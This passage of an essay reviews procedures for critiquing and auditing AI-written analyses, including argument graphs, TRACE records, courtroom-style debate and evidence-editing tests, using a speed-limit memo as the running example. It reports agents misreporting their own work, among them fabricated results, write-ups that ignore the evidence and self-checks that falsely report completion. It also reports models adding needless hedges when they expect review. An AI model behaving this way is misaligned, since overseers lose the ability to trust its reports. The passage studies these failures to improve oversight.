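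One of the tool's built-in examples is *Popov v. Hayashi*, a lawsuit over who owned a baseball. The example produces 77 arguments and 24 attacks. Under one rule, if Popov testified that he had full control of the ball, then normally he did. Another rule undercuts it, because inconsistent testimony is unreliable and Popov's was inconsistent. Users can ask why a conclusion is labelled "in" or "out" and see the objections and replies that led to the label. They can also switch off an assumption and see which conclusions change. A councillor could use this to see how much depends on the counters having worked. Bowers and colleagues describe the tool but don't test whether it helps people reason.

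In *Rashomon Memory* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026), models write the attacks themselves. In the running example, a company gave a client a 15% discount and must decide whether to offer similar terms to the client's subsidiary. One model records the discount as a way of building trust, another as lost profit and a third as a risky precedent. Each model proposes an answer and attacks the other models' answers, and a program computes the grounded extension. If all the proposals attack one another, the system reports the disagreement instead of choosing a proposal.

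Sadowski and Chudziak call the reliability of the model-written graph the central open problem, because one misplaced arrow can reverse a verdict. If a model recorded "the counters show no fall" as an attack on the council's claim instead of on the traffic objection, the third row of the table would wrongly change from "in" to "out", even though the program calculated correctly.

### Keeping a record

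*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a standard record for the whole process. It has fields for the claim, the kind of reasoning the claim needs, the evidence, the warrants, the objections and their attack graph, any missing evidence, and the verdict. The fields are typed, so software can check what kind of entry each one contains. The record also marks whether the author stated each part of the argument, supplied it when asked, or left it for the evaluator to reconstruct. For the speed-limit memo, it would mark "nothing else changed" as reconstructed, so the author would get no credit for it.

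TRACE also requires a system to write a record with a verdict before it makes any lasting change, such as saving a conclusion to its memory or approving a plan. The system can add corrections but can't edit the original record, and it must never treat an incomplete record as approval. This is useful because one memo's conclusion can easily become the next memo's source. Without the rule, "the limit cut crashes by 20%" could enter a city's files and appear a year later in a budget report as an established fact.

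The verdict doesn't decide what anyone should do. Chang and Chang leave that to whoever uses the record.

TRACE's main example is a one-sentence argument that schools should pay for music programmes to improve maths results, because pupils who learn music do better in maths. TRACE divides it into three claims, each with its own verdict.

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Students who take music lessons score higher | Provisionally accepted, if the data support it | It only describes a pattern |
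| Funding lessons would raise scores | Deferred | The pattern doesn't establish the cause |
| Schools should fund lessons for this purpose | Rejected as stated | It relies on the second claim and ignores alternatives such as tutoring |

The attack graph contains three objections to the original argument. Family income could explain both the lessons and the scores. Schools might steer children who are already good at maths towards music. Controlled studies have generally not found the effect. A defender replies to the first objection that some studies control for income, but the evaluator finds that they do so only partly, so the objection stands. The argument would have failed even if this reply had succeeded, because the other two objections are unanswered.

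The record then lists the evidence that would settle the second claim, such as a randomized trial of music lessons. It also includes a conclusion the author could defend, which is that music lessons may be worth funding for their musical benefits.

Chang and Chang also state that when all the evidence is observational and the claim is about what an action would cause, debate can't justify a verdict more precise than the evidence and the agreed assumptions allow. Suppose everyone agrees that the city would have had between 160 and 200 crashes under the old speed limit. Then the new limit prevented between 0 and 40. Further argument about the same figures can't narrow that range, but a comparison with streets that kept the old limit might.

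The TRACE paper describes a design and reports no performance results. A language model can fill in much of the record, so the record can contain the same mistakes as a memo. Chang and Chang reply that separate fields make mistakes easier to check, and that someone still has to measure how reliably models fill them in. They propose comparing their eight-stage procedure with a model that writes the whole record at once, which would show whether the stages are worth the extra work.

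### Leaving the verdict to an expert

In *Elenchus* (Allen, 2026), a person defends a position and a language model questions it. The person starts with statements they accept (commitments) and may add statements they reject (denials). The model looks for tensions, which are sets of commitments and denials that can't be maintained together. The person can resolve a tension by withdrawing a statement, refining it, or contesting the model's claim that the statements conflict.

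A councillor might say that the new limit caused the whole 20% fall in crashes, and also that crashes fell by 18% on streets that kept the old limit. The model would flag that the two statements conflict. The councillor could withdraw the first statement, refine it to say that the limit caused part of the fall, or contest the conflict by replying that the other streets had been resurfaced that year. If the councillor withdraws or refines a statement, the system records the conflict as a rule that the councillor now accepts. If the councillor contests the conflict, the system drops it.

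Allen tested Elenchus on a 350-word section of PROV-O, a standard vocabulary for recording where data came from and who changed it. The model extracted ten commitments from the text and raised seven challenges. One concerned how an "entity", which the standard defines as a thing with fixed aspects, can change. Six of the seven matched issues in a history of the standard that Moreau and colleagues had compiled from 8,820 emails, 666 logged issues and 152 teleconferences. The session ended with 19 commitments and nine recorded rules.

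These are good questions to get from 350 words, but the person answering them had co-edited the PROV specifications and already knew the issues. Allen says the test did not measure whether Elenchus can reveal a problem an expert has missed. The standard and its history were also public, so the model may have learned about the disputes in training.

A second result is only weak evidence about PROV. Allen ran the nine rules through a reasoning program and found that they don't chain together. One rule leads from the first statement to a second and another leads from the second to a third, but the program doesn't derive the third from the first. Allen connects this to a decision by PROV's designers to keep a small core separate from its extensions. But apart from trivial cases, the program accepts only the exact rules that the expert agreed to, so almost any nine rules would give the same result.

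The expert's authority protects the position against bad objections, which take little time to dismiss, but it also lets the expert dismiss a good one. In the councillor's case, nobody would then check whether the other streets had been resurfaced.

### A courtroom for claims

*Courtroom-Style Multi-Agent Debate* (Chowdhury, Beg and colleagues, 2026) compares verdicts with known answers. Its system, PROClaim, treats a claim about COVID-19 as a court case. A plaintiff argues that the claim is true and a defence lawyer argues that it is false. In every round, both can call expert witnesses and search for more evidence, while a critic scores them. The two sides then swap positions and argue the case again. Finally, three judges, each running on a different model, read everything and vote.

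The researchers tested PROClaim on 120 claims that were definitely true or false.

| Method | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| One call to GPT-5-mini with retrieved evidence | 85.8% |
| PROClaim | 81.7% |
| PROClaim with one judge | 78.3% |
| PROClaim without side-swapping | 77.5% |
| PROClaim without repeated searches | 74.2% |
| Standard debate | 71.7% |

Chowdhury and colleagues emphasise the 10-point gain over standard debate. But the standard debates had at most 12 pieces of evidence on average, compared with about 68 for PROClaim, so the courtroom format doesn't explain the whole gain. Removing repeated searching made a larger difference than removing any other part they tested. With only 120 claims, each percentage has a margin of error of about 6 to 8 points. The benefit of having three judges instead of one amounts to four claims.

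The same uncertainty applies to GPT-5-mini's lead, which is only five claims. Even so, PROClaim, which used GPT-5-mini as its plaintiff, did no better than that model working alone with about 19 passages. Chowdhury and colleagues argue that PROClaim is easier to inspect and that a single call cannot test its own consistency. A full transcript can help someone trace a mistake, but these results give no reason to expect PROClaim to be more accurate than a capable model with good evidence.

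### The burden of proof

When the judges couldn't decide, PROClaim counted the claim as true. Chowdhury and colleagues call this the burden of refutation and compare the claim to a defendant presumed innocent. Every structured procedure needs a burden of proof, which is a rule about which side loses when the evidence doesn't settle the matter.

| Procedure | What happens when neither side wins | Effect on the council's claim |
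|---|---|---|
| PROClaim | An inconclusive verdict counts as "supported" | It passes |
| CHAL | The defender adds an open question | It keeps its strength |
| Elenchus | The system drops a contested tension | It stands |
| Attack graph | Arguments that attack each other equally are undecided | It is undecided |
| TRACE | The record defers and names the missing evidence | No one may treat the record as approval |

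PROClaim's comparison with a defendant is strained, because its plaintiff argues for the claim, and the plaintiff in an ordinary lawsuit has to prove the case. Treating inconclusive claims as supported makes some sense for this test, in which every claim was true or false and the judges were too inclined to reject claims or abstain. It would be a poor choice for the speed-limit memo, because without a traffic count the judges should find the council's claim inconclusive, and PROClaim would then report it as supported.

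Always putting the burden of proof on the author would be just as bad, because a critic could block any memo by raising endless doubts. The default-and-challenge view suggests a middle course. Once a critic gives a specific reason for doubt, such as the lack of traffic figures, an unresolved exchange should count against the causal claim, at least when a ministry is about to act on it.

### Truth and persuasion

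An adjudicator might reward the better-sounding argument instead of the correct one. Khan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two models read a story, then one argued for the right answer to a question about it and the other for a wrong answer. The judge could not read the story but could see which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. Model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate, which suggests that persuasive skill helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent.

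This result was encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. The story contained the answer, one debater always defended it, and software could verify the quotations. In the speed-limit case, the traffic count may not be in anyone's file, and both sides may be wrong about the cause. The models tested are also several generations old.

PROClaim's three judge models were given the evidence, but they still made systematic mistakes. All three rejected claims or abstained too often. DeepSeek-R1 rejected too many true claims, while Hermes 3 often abstained on them. Because the judges made different mistakes, a vote could cancel some of them out.

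Agreement among the judges was an unreliable sign that they were right. Without repeated searches, their agreement (kappa) rose from 0.47 to 0.60, while accuracy fell by 7.5 points. With less evidence, they more often agreed on the wrong answer. This is a problem for PROClaim, which calculates its confidence in a verdict mainly from how many judges voted for it. Agreement did predict accuracy across the whole test, but a reader can't tell from a unanimous vote whether the judges were missing evidence.

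In *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2026), advocates argue for competing answers from language models, and a judge, sometimes with a jury, scores the answers. The paper reports better agreement with human judgments than earlier methods on three benchmarks. Hiding which model wrote each answer and giving the advocates different roles also reduced the judge's bias towards longer answers and answers in a particular position. These safeguards are useful, but a verdict that matches human judgment can still be wrong, because a person could also prefer a confident memo that credits the speed limit over a hesitant one that mentions traffic.

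The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, the chance of ranking two answers wrongly shrinks towards zero as the debate continues. More rounds can average out random errors, but they can't remove an error that the judge makes every time, such as overlooking the same unstated assumption. Madiraju's finding that models accepted most solutions that had a missing step suggests that this kind of error is common, at least in small models.

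None of these newer studies repeats Khan and colleagues' central test, which varied how persuasive each side was while keeping the facts the same, so it is unclear whether the honest side still has an advantage with current models, which write much more persuasively. CHAL's results also show that an adjudicator can apply its standard consistently and still reach a verdict that depends on which standard the user chose.

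Even a fairly accurate adjudicator can do harm when its verdicts force revisions. Suppose a critic raises ten objections, of which three are valid, roughly the share of Claude Opus 4.5's objections that human raters accepted. An adjudicator that is right 80% of the time will, on average, uphold 2.4 of the three valid objections and 1.4 of the seven invalid ones. More than a third of the forced revisions would address invalid objections.

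Some disputes can be resolved by checking a record rather than judging arguments. For example, a model could argue persuasively that the traffic counters were out of service or that they were working, but the city's maintenance log would settle the question.

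## Whether following a procedure makes a conclusion justified

Suppose a city puts its speed-limit memo through the whole process, with a list of rival explanations, a critic, a written reply to each objection and a verdict on each exchange. The memo passes, with a complete record attached. People could take three views of what this does for its conclusion. The strongest view is that surviving a proper procedure is what makes a conclusion justified, so passing settles the question. A more modest view is that passing is evidence that the conclusion is justified, and can mislead as any evidence can. The most cautious view is that the procedure does not make the conclusion any better justified and only lets other people inspect the reasoning.

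### Pure and imperfect procedures

The philosopher John Rawls, writing about justice, drew a distinction that also helps here. A fair lottery has no correct winner before the draw, and whoever wins is the right winner, provided that nobody cheated. Rawls calls this pure procedural justice. A criminal trial is different, because the defendant either committed the crime or didn't, whatever the jury decides. A court can follow every rule and still convict an innocent person, so Rawls calls this imperfect procedural justice.

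In *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, Peter (2008) applies the pure version to democracy. In her view, a democratic decision is legitimate if it comes from a process that meets conditions of political and epistemic (knowledge-related) fairness, with no separate standard for the correct decision. One of her reasons is that people reasonably disagree about which outcomes are best. That reason doesn't apply to the speed limit. The council and its critics may want different things from their roads, but the number of crashes the limit prevented doesn't depend on what they want or how they discuss it.

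The city's procedure is therefore at best an imperfect way of finding the truth. This doesn't yet refute the strongest view, because a conclusion can be both justified and false. Someone who holds that view can accept that there is a fact about the crashes and still say that being justified consists in having met objections properly. Many people would similarly say that a jury was justified in convicting an innocent person on strong evidence. To test the view, we need a case where the procedure runs smoothly and the conclusion looks unjustified as well as false.

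### When the author and the critic share an assumption

Suppose a city lowered the speed limit on half its streets, and crashes fell there but stayed level on the rest. The author, a language model, attributes the drop to the lower limit. The critic, another model, objects that traffic may have fallen. The author replies that lighter traffic would have reduced crashes on the other streets too, and a third model, the adjudicator, accepts the reply.

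The reply works only if traffic changed by about the same amount everywhere. But a bridge closure that spring reduced traffic on the streets with the new limit and not on the others. The closure was on the city's public list of roadworks, but none of the three models checked the list, because they all assumed that traffic rises and falls uniformly across a city.

The memo passed every step of the procedure, but a local traffic engineer would have immediately asked about the bridge. If an analysis must answer the objections that a competent person in the field would raise, the memo is unjustified. Under the strongest view, it is still justified because it passed every step.

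Now suppose there was no bridge closure, and a navigation app had sent drivers down other streets without anyone outside the company knowing. The conclusion is still false, but it would be unfair to criticize the memo for missing this, and calling the conclusion justified seems reasonable. The three models exchanged the same messages in both cases, but only in the first could someone outside the exchange have raised a good objection.

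Pragma-dialectics, a school in the philosophy of argument, treats argument as a discussion that aims to resolve a disagreement, and sets out rules for conducting it reasonably. Siegel and Biro, in *The Pragma-Dialectician's Dilemma*, object that people can obey the rules and still reach an unjustified resolution, because they may share unjustified beliefs or a bad rule of inference. The three models shared a bad rule of inference, that traffic falls everywhere or nowhere. Lumer, in *The Epistemic/Epistemological Theory of Argument*, reports the same criticism of Jürgen Habermas and other writers who make agreement the goal of argument.

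Garssen and van Laar defend the school in *A pragma-dialectical response to objectivist epistemic challenges* (2010). They argue that the aim of resolving disagreements can supply a standard for good argument. They are right, since a discussant who dodges every question has plainly done something wrong. But rules for resolving a disagreement don't help when there is none, and the three models did not disagree about how traffic behaves. Garssen and van Laar also repeat Biro and Siegel's suggestion that critical discussion might be a method for arriving at justified beliefs. This is a version of the modest view, because it is a claim about what the method tends to produce.

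### Longino's conditions for criticism

A better defence of the strongest view is that the three models didn't follow a proper procedure. The philosopher Helen Longino argues in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* that only background assumptions can connect data to explanations, since the data may be correlations while the hypothesis asserts a cause. In her account, criticism from people with different points of view keeps those assumptions from being merely personal, provided the community meets four conditions.

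| Condition | What it requires | The three models |
|---|---|---|
| Public forums | Recognised places to criticise evidence, methods and assumptions | Met if the city publishes the exchange |
| Uptake | Beliefs that change over time in response to criticism | Met if a verdict can change the memo |
| Public standards | Shared criteria that make a criticism relevant | Met if the city publishes the adjudicator's instructions |
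| Equality of intellectual authority | Agreement that comes from dialogue among all relevant perspectives | Not met, because nobody who knew the roads took part |

The last condition forbids leaving out a relevant point of view, but it doesn't give everyone an equal say on everything regardless of training. Longino wants to prevent any set of assumptions from dominating "simply by virtue of its commonality or invisibility", as the assumption about traffic did. More copies of the same model would not have helped. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods that improve models through written feedback, likewise concludes that spreading criticism across several models works only if they are genuinely diverse.

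This defence saves the strongest view, but it means that a complete record no longer shows that the procedure was complete. The city also has to know which perspectives were relevant, and it learns that the engineer's was relevant only by finding out about the bridge. Longino doesn't rest everything on procedure either, since she calls observation and experiment the "least defeasible grounds" for judging a theory.

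The modest view, on which a pass is evidence that the conclusion is justified, handles the case better. By Bayes' rule, after a pass, the odds that a conclusion is justified equal the prior odds times the ratio of the pass rate for justified conclusions to the pass rate for unjustified ones.

Suppose half of all memos have justified conclusions, and 90% of those pass a critic's review. If 30% of the unjustified ones also pass, a memo that passes has a 75% chance of having a justified conclusion. If the critic shares most of the author's assumptions, so that 80% of the unjustified ones pass, the chance is only about 53%. Passing the same procedure can therefore be substantial evidence that a conclusion is justified, or almost no evidence.

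A reliabilist would stop here, since reliabilism judges a procedure by its track record. But no study described so far measured both rates for causal analyses like the council's. POPPER's error rates come closest, but they concern coincidences in shuffled data.

### Steps performed without effect

A procedure can also fail because a model carries out the steps without letting them affect its answer. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested for this by editing the evidence. They gave research agents 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell data, which records gene activity one cell at a time. Each question came with data files that contained the answer, and the researchers made three further kinds of file:

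- Neutral edits shuffled and renamed the cells and left the evidence alone.
- Withdrawals removed the evidence, for instance by deleting the gene in question.
- Reversals made the data support a different option, for instance by moving a gene's activity to another type of cell.

The researchers used a statistic they had chosen in advance to confirm that each edit had the intended effect. The same agents then worked on every version, with the same prompt and no web access.

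Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data at all. When the evidence was missing, they reported in 35% of runs that the data were insufficient to answer the question, but still gave the original answer in 84% of those runs. When the data pointed the other way, they followed it in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%, mostly without mentioning any conflict. The two GPT-5.6 models did about the same.

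In one run, the agent had to name the gene that identifies endothelial cells, which line blood vessels. It noticed that the gene PECAM1 was not in the file, then answered PECAM1 because it was "the only option left". The benchmark marked the answer correct.

Zhang and Li combine the tests into one score. A run counts only if the agent is right on the original data, changes its answer or flags the gap after a withdrawal, and follows a reversal. The Claude agents scored 41%.

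Part of this result comes from the format, which made agents choose an option even when none had support. When Zhang and Li added an option saying that the data were insufficient, the Claude agents gave the original answer less than half as often after the evidence was withdrawn. A biologist who knows that PECAM1 marks those cells also has good grounds for choosing it, though those grounds aren't in the file.

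The problem is that the write-up presents an analysis that did not affect the conclusion. Prior knowledge seems to be a large part of the reason. When the researchers replaced every gene name with a code in ten of the questions, the share of runs that followed reversed data rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could analyse the data well enough, but when they recognised the genes, they often went with what they already believed. A model that has read many times that lower speed limits save lives might likewise go with that belief instead of a traffic count.

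*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence about self-checking. Ten scientists proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and set the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Nine agents attempted each follow-up. The agents had all the conditions in their instructions and no time limit, and software relaunched them up to five times to review their own work.

None of the 135 resulting papers met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check, where one failed item is enough to fail. In 90 papers the text didn't match the code, in 85 the numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 reported work that the agent had not done. GPT-6 Astra's papers did best, with 11 of 15 passing the integrity check, but this lead is somewhat suspect because GPT-6 Astra was also the grader.

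The researchers also read 64 of the runs. In 58 they found what they call lenient self-verification, where an agent takes a narrow check as proof that it met a broad requirement or accepts a result despite contrary evidence. In 34, an agent recognised that it had missed a requirement but documented the shortfall or carried on instead of fixing it.

Claude Fable 5 gives an example of the first fault. It planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that every experiment had run. That program took its list of experiments from the launch script, so it reported 41 out of 41 complete even though four planned experiments were missing. This is a small-scale version of the bridge case, because the work and the check relied on the same incomplete list.

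Lee and colleagues had no comparison group without the relaunches, so self-review may have removed some faults. It clearly left a great many.

An outside reader can at least measure whether authors engage with criticism. *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (2026) uses a model to split each critique into separate demands and label whether the reply answered, conceded, partly addressed or dropped each one. The labels don't depend on who is right. This method would flag a reply that changes the subject, but it would not flag the speed-limit memo. The memo's reply about the other streets addresses the objection as stated and gives a reason, so it would be labelled "answered".

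### Training the habit into the model

The procedures so far sit outside the model. A developer could instead train the model to question its assumptions as it writes. Sathish (2026), in *Pramana*, tried this with Navya-Nyaya, a school of Indian logic that treats the source of a belief as part of the argument for it. The trained model should work through six phases:

1. Say what is in doubt.
2. Identify the source of each piece of knowledge, such as perception or testimony.
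3. Build an argument that states its general rule and gives an example.
4. Test the conclusion by supposing it false.
5. Look for fallacies.
6. Decide whether the result is knowledge or still a hypothesis.

The third phase is the interesting one for unstated assumptions, because it makes the author write down the warrant, which the council never did.

Sathish trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 55 worked logic problems and tested it on ten new ones. It answered all ten correctly but followed the required format in only four. Sathish takes this to mean that the model learned the content of the reasoning without the form. The result is equally consistent with the model already being able to solve such puzzles and the six phases of the procedure making little difference. With only ten problems, a perfect score is also compatible with a true success rate of about 70%. Logic puzzles state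 everything needed to solve them, so the test provides no information about premises that a question leaves out.

Large developers also publish rules for how their models should behave and use them to guide training. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec asks models to state their assumptions when a request is unclear, to express uncertainty, and to avoid agreeing with users just to please them. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 asks Claude to examine convenient conclusions at least as strictly as inconvenient ones. Following either document's guidance would have improved the answer about the speed limit. But both describe a standard and leave the steps to the model, and publishing a standard doesn't show that models meet it. On Zhang and Li's single-cell questions, every model from the two companies flagged the missing evidence in fewer than half of its runs.

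Training would extend the habit to every answer, including a quick reply to a resident that nobody would send to a critic. An outside procedure lets a different model do the checking with different records, and a city can change the procedure without retraining anything. Kelly (2025) argues in *The Epistemic Suite* that training on people's ratings moves human judgement into the model so that people have less to do afterwards, while outside diagnosis deliberately leaves them responsible for judging. A developer can do both, but none of these studies compares them on the same analyses.

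### What challenge costs

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* notes that criticism based on outside tools, such as searches and test runs, needs extra infrastructure and slows down badly as its use grows. It also works only in fields where something can verify the answer. Even then, a model may receive a correct result and misjudge what caused it, so an accurate traffic count would not guarantee a sound explanation.

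The delay can be short compared with the time the work takes, though. The papers in Lee and colleagues' study each took about 14 hours to produce and less than half an hour to grade. Giving the agent more time is less promising, because among papers by the same agent, those from longer runs were no better than those from shorter ones.

Bad objections lower a model's accuracy. In an experiment on older models, Chang and Geng let each model answer 1,000 causal questions and then told it authoritatively that a false causal claim was the correct interpretation. Accuracy fell by between 4 and 9 percentage points, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropping from 99.4% to 95.4%. A critique of its causal reasoning then brought Sonnet back to 98.0%, and all five models regained more than half of what they had lost. A good critic can therefore repair much of the damage from a bad one, but this takes another round.

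Endless doubt is probably the drawback that worries careful writers most. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) measures how many unsupported qualifications models add to scientific paragraphs. When the prompt asked only for polishing, every model stayed at the level of the human originals. GPT models added qualifications whenever the prompt asked them to check the claims, and even Claude Opus 5.5 added some when asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns. The models seem to withdraw claims to pre-empt criticism.

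The measure may be too harsh, because it treats doubts from the model's own review as baseless. The caveat "assuming nothing else changed" would count against the speed-limit memo, although it is the most useful thing the memo could add. Still, a model that hedges just because it expects a review will hedge sound and unsound claims alike, so readers can't use the hedges to tell them apart.

Requiring a stated target for each objection, as CHAL does, would limit some of these drawbacks. Kelly's method also calls for suspending the diagnosis, and logging the suspension, once further rounds bring no new insight.

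### Procedures as a means of audit

Procedures are useful even where they add little to a conclusion's justification. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) consider a world in which AI agents produce and curate much of what people know. Nobody can master every subject, so people have always relied on what others tell them, and they will increasingly rely on agents that rely on other agents. Marchal and colleagues warn that people could stop reviewing this work. They want agents to show competence, good intellectual conduct and falsifiability, and they want technical systems that trace where information came from.

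In the bridge case, the procedure failed to justify the conclusion, but the full record makes the mistake easier to find. If a memo contains only the sentence "the limit cut crashes by 20%", the traffic engineer has nothing to correct. The full record contains the sentence "lighter traffic would have reduced crashes on the other streets too", and an engineer who knows about the bridge can see in a minute that this is wrong.

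A record can also mislead people who never read it. In *Adversarial Social Epistemology for Assemblies of Humans and Large Language Models*, Moldoveanu and Baum (2026) point out that public claims rest on long chains of testimony, inference, official certification and unspoken trust. They draw on a theory of language in which people who assert something commit to defending it, and their listeners may become entitled to rely on it. They study how people with something to gain exploit this arrangement by omitting, colouring or inventing information, or by leaving it vague.

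The label "Passed adversarial review" would be easy to exploit. A council could choose a critic that shares its assumptions, run the procedure until the memo passed and publish only the last verdict. Moldoveanu and Baum propose auditing the chain of inferences, which for the memo would mean publishing every run, including the failed ones. Kelly sees a similar danger in official-looking explanations, which can make an answer more persuasive without making it better. Kelly therefore treats a model's statement that it has carried out a check as something to examine, not as evidence.

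Zhang and Li give a short proof that reading the record isn't enough to show that the steps mattered. For any record an agent could produce, a second agent could produce the identical record from the same data yet behave differently if the data changed. An auditor who sees only that record has to give both agents the same mark, although only one follows the evidence.

Automated auditors also need the right instructions. Zhang and Li gave a model the original answer key and asked it to judge the runs on reversed data. Given a run that followed the data and one that ignored it, the judge preferred the first only about 12% of the time. When they told it to grade whether the answer fitted the evidence, the figure rose above 70%.

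An auditor can get around the proof by changing the evidence and running the analysis again. This is awkward with a human analyst, who remembers the first version, but easy with a model started afresh. For the speed-limit memo, the auditor could swap the two crash totals, so that crashes rise from 160 to 200, and leave the rest of the file unchanged. If the new memo still concludes that the limit prevented crashes, that conclusion did not come from the crash figures.
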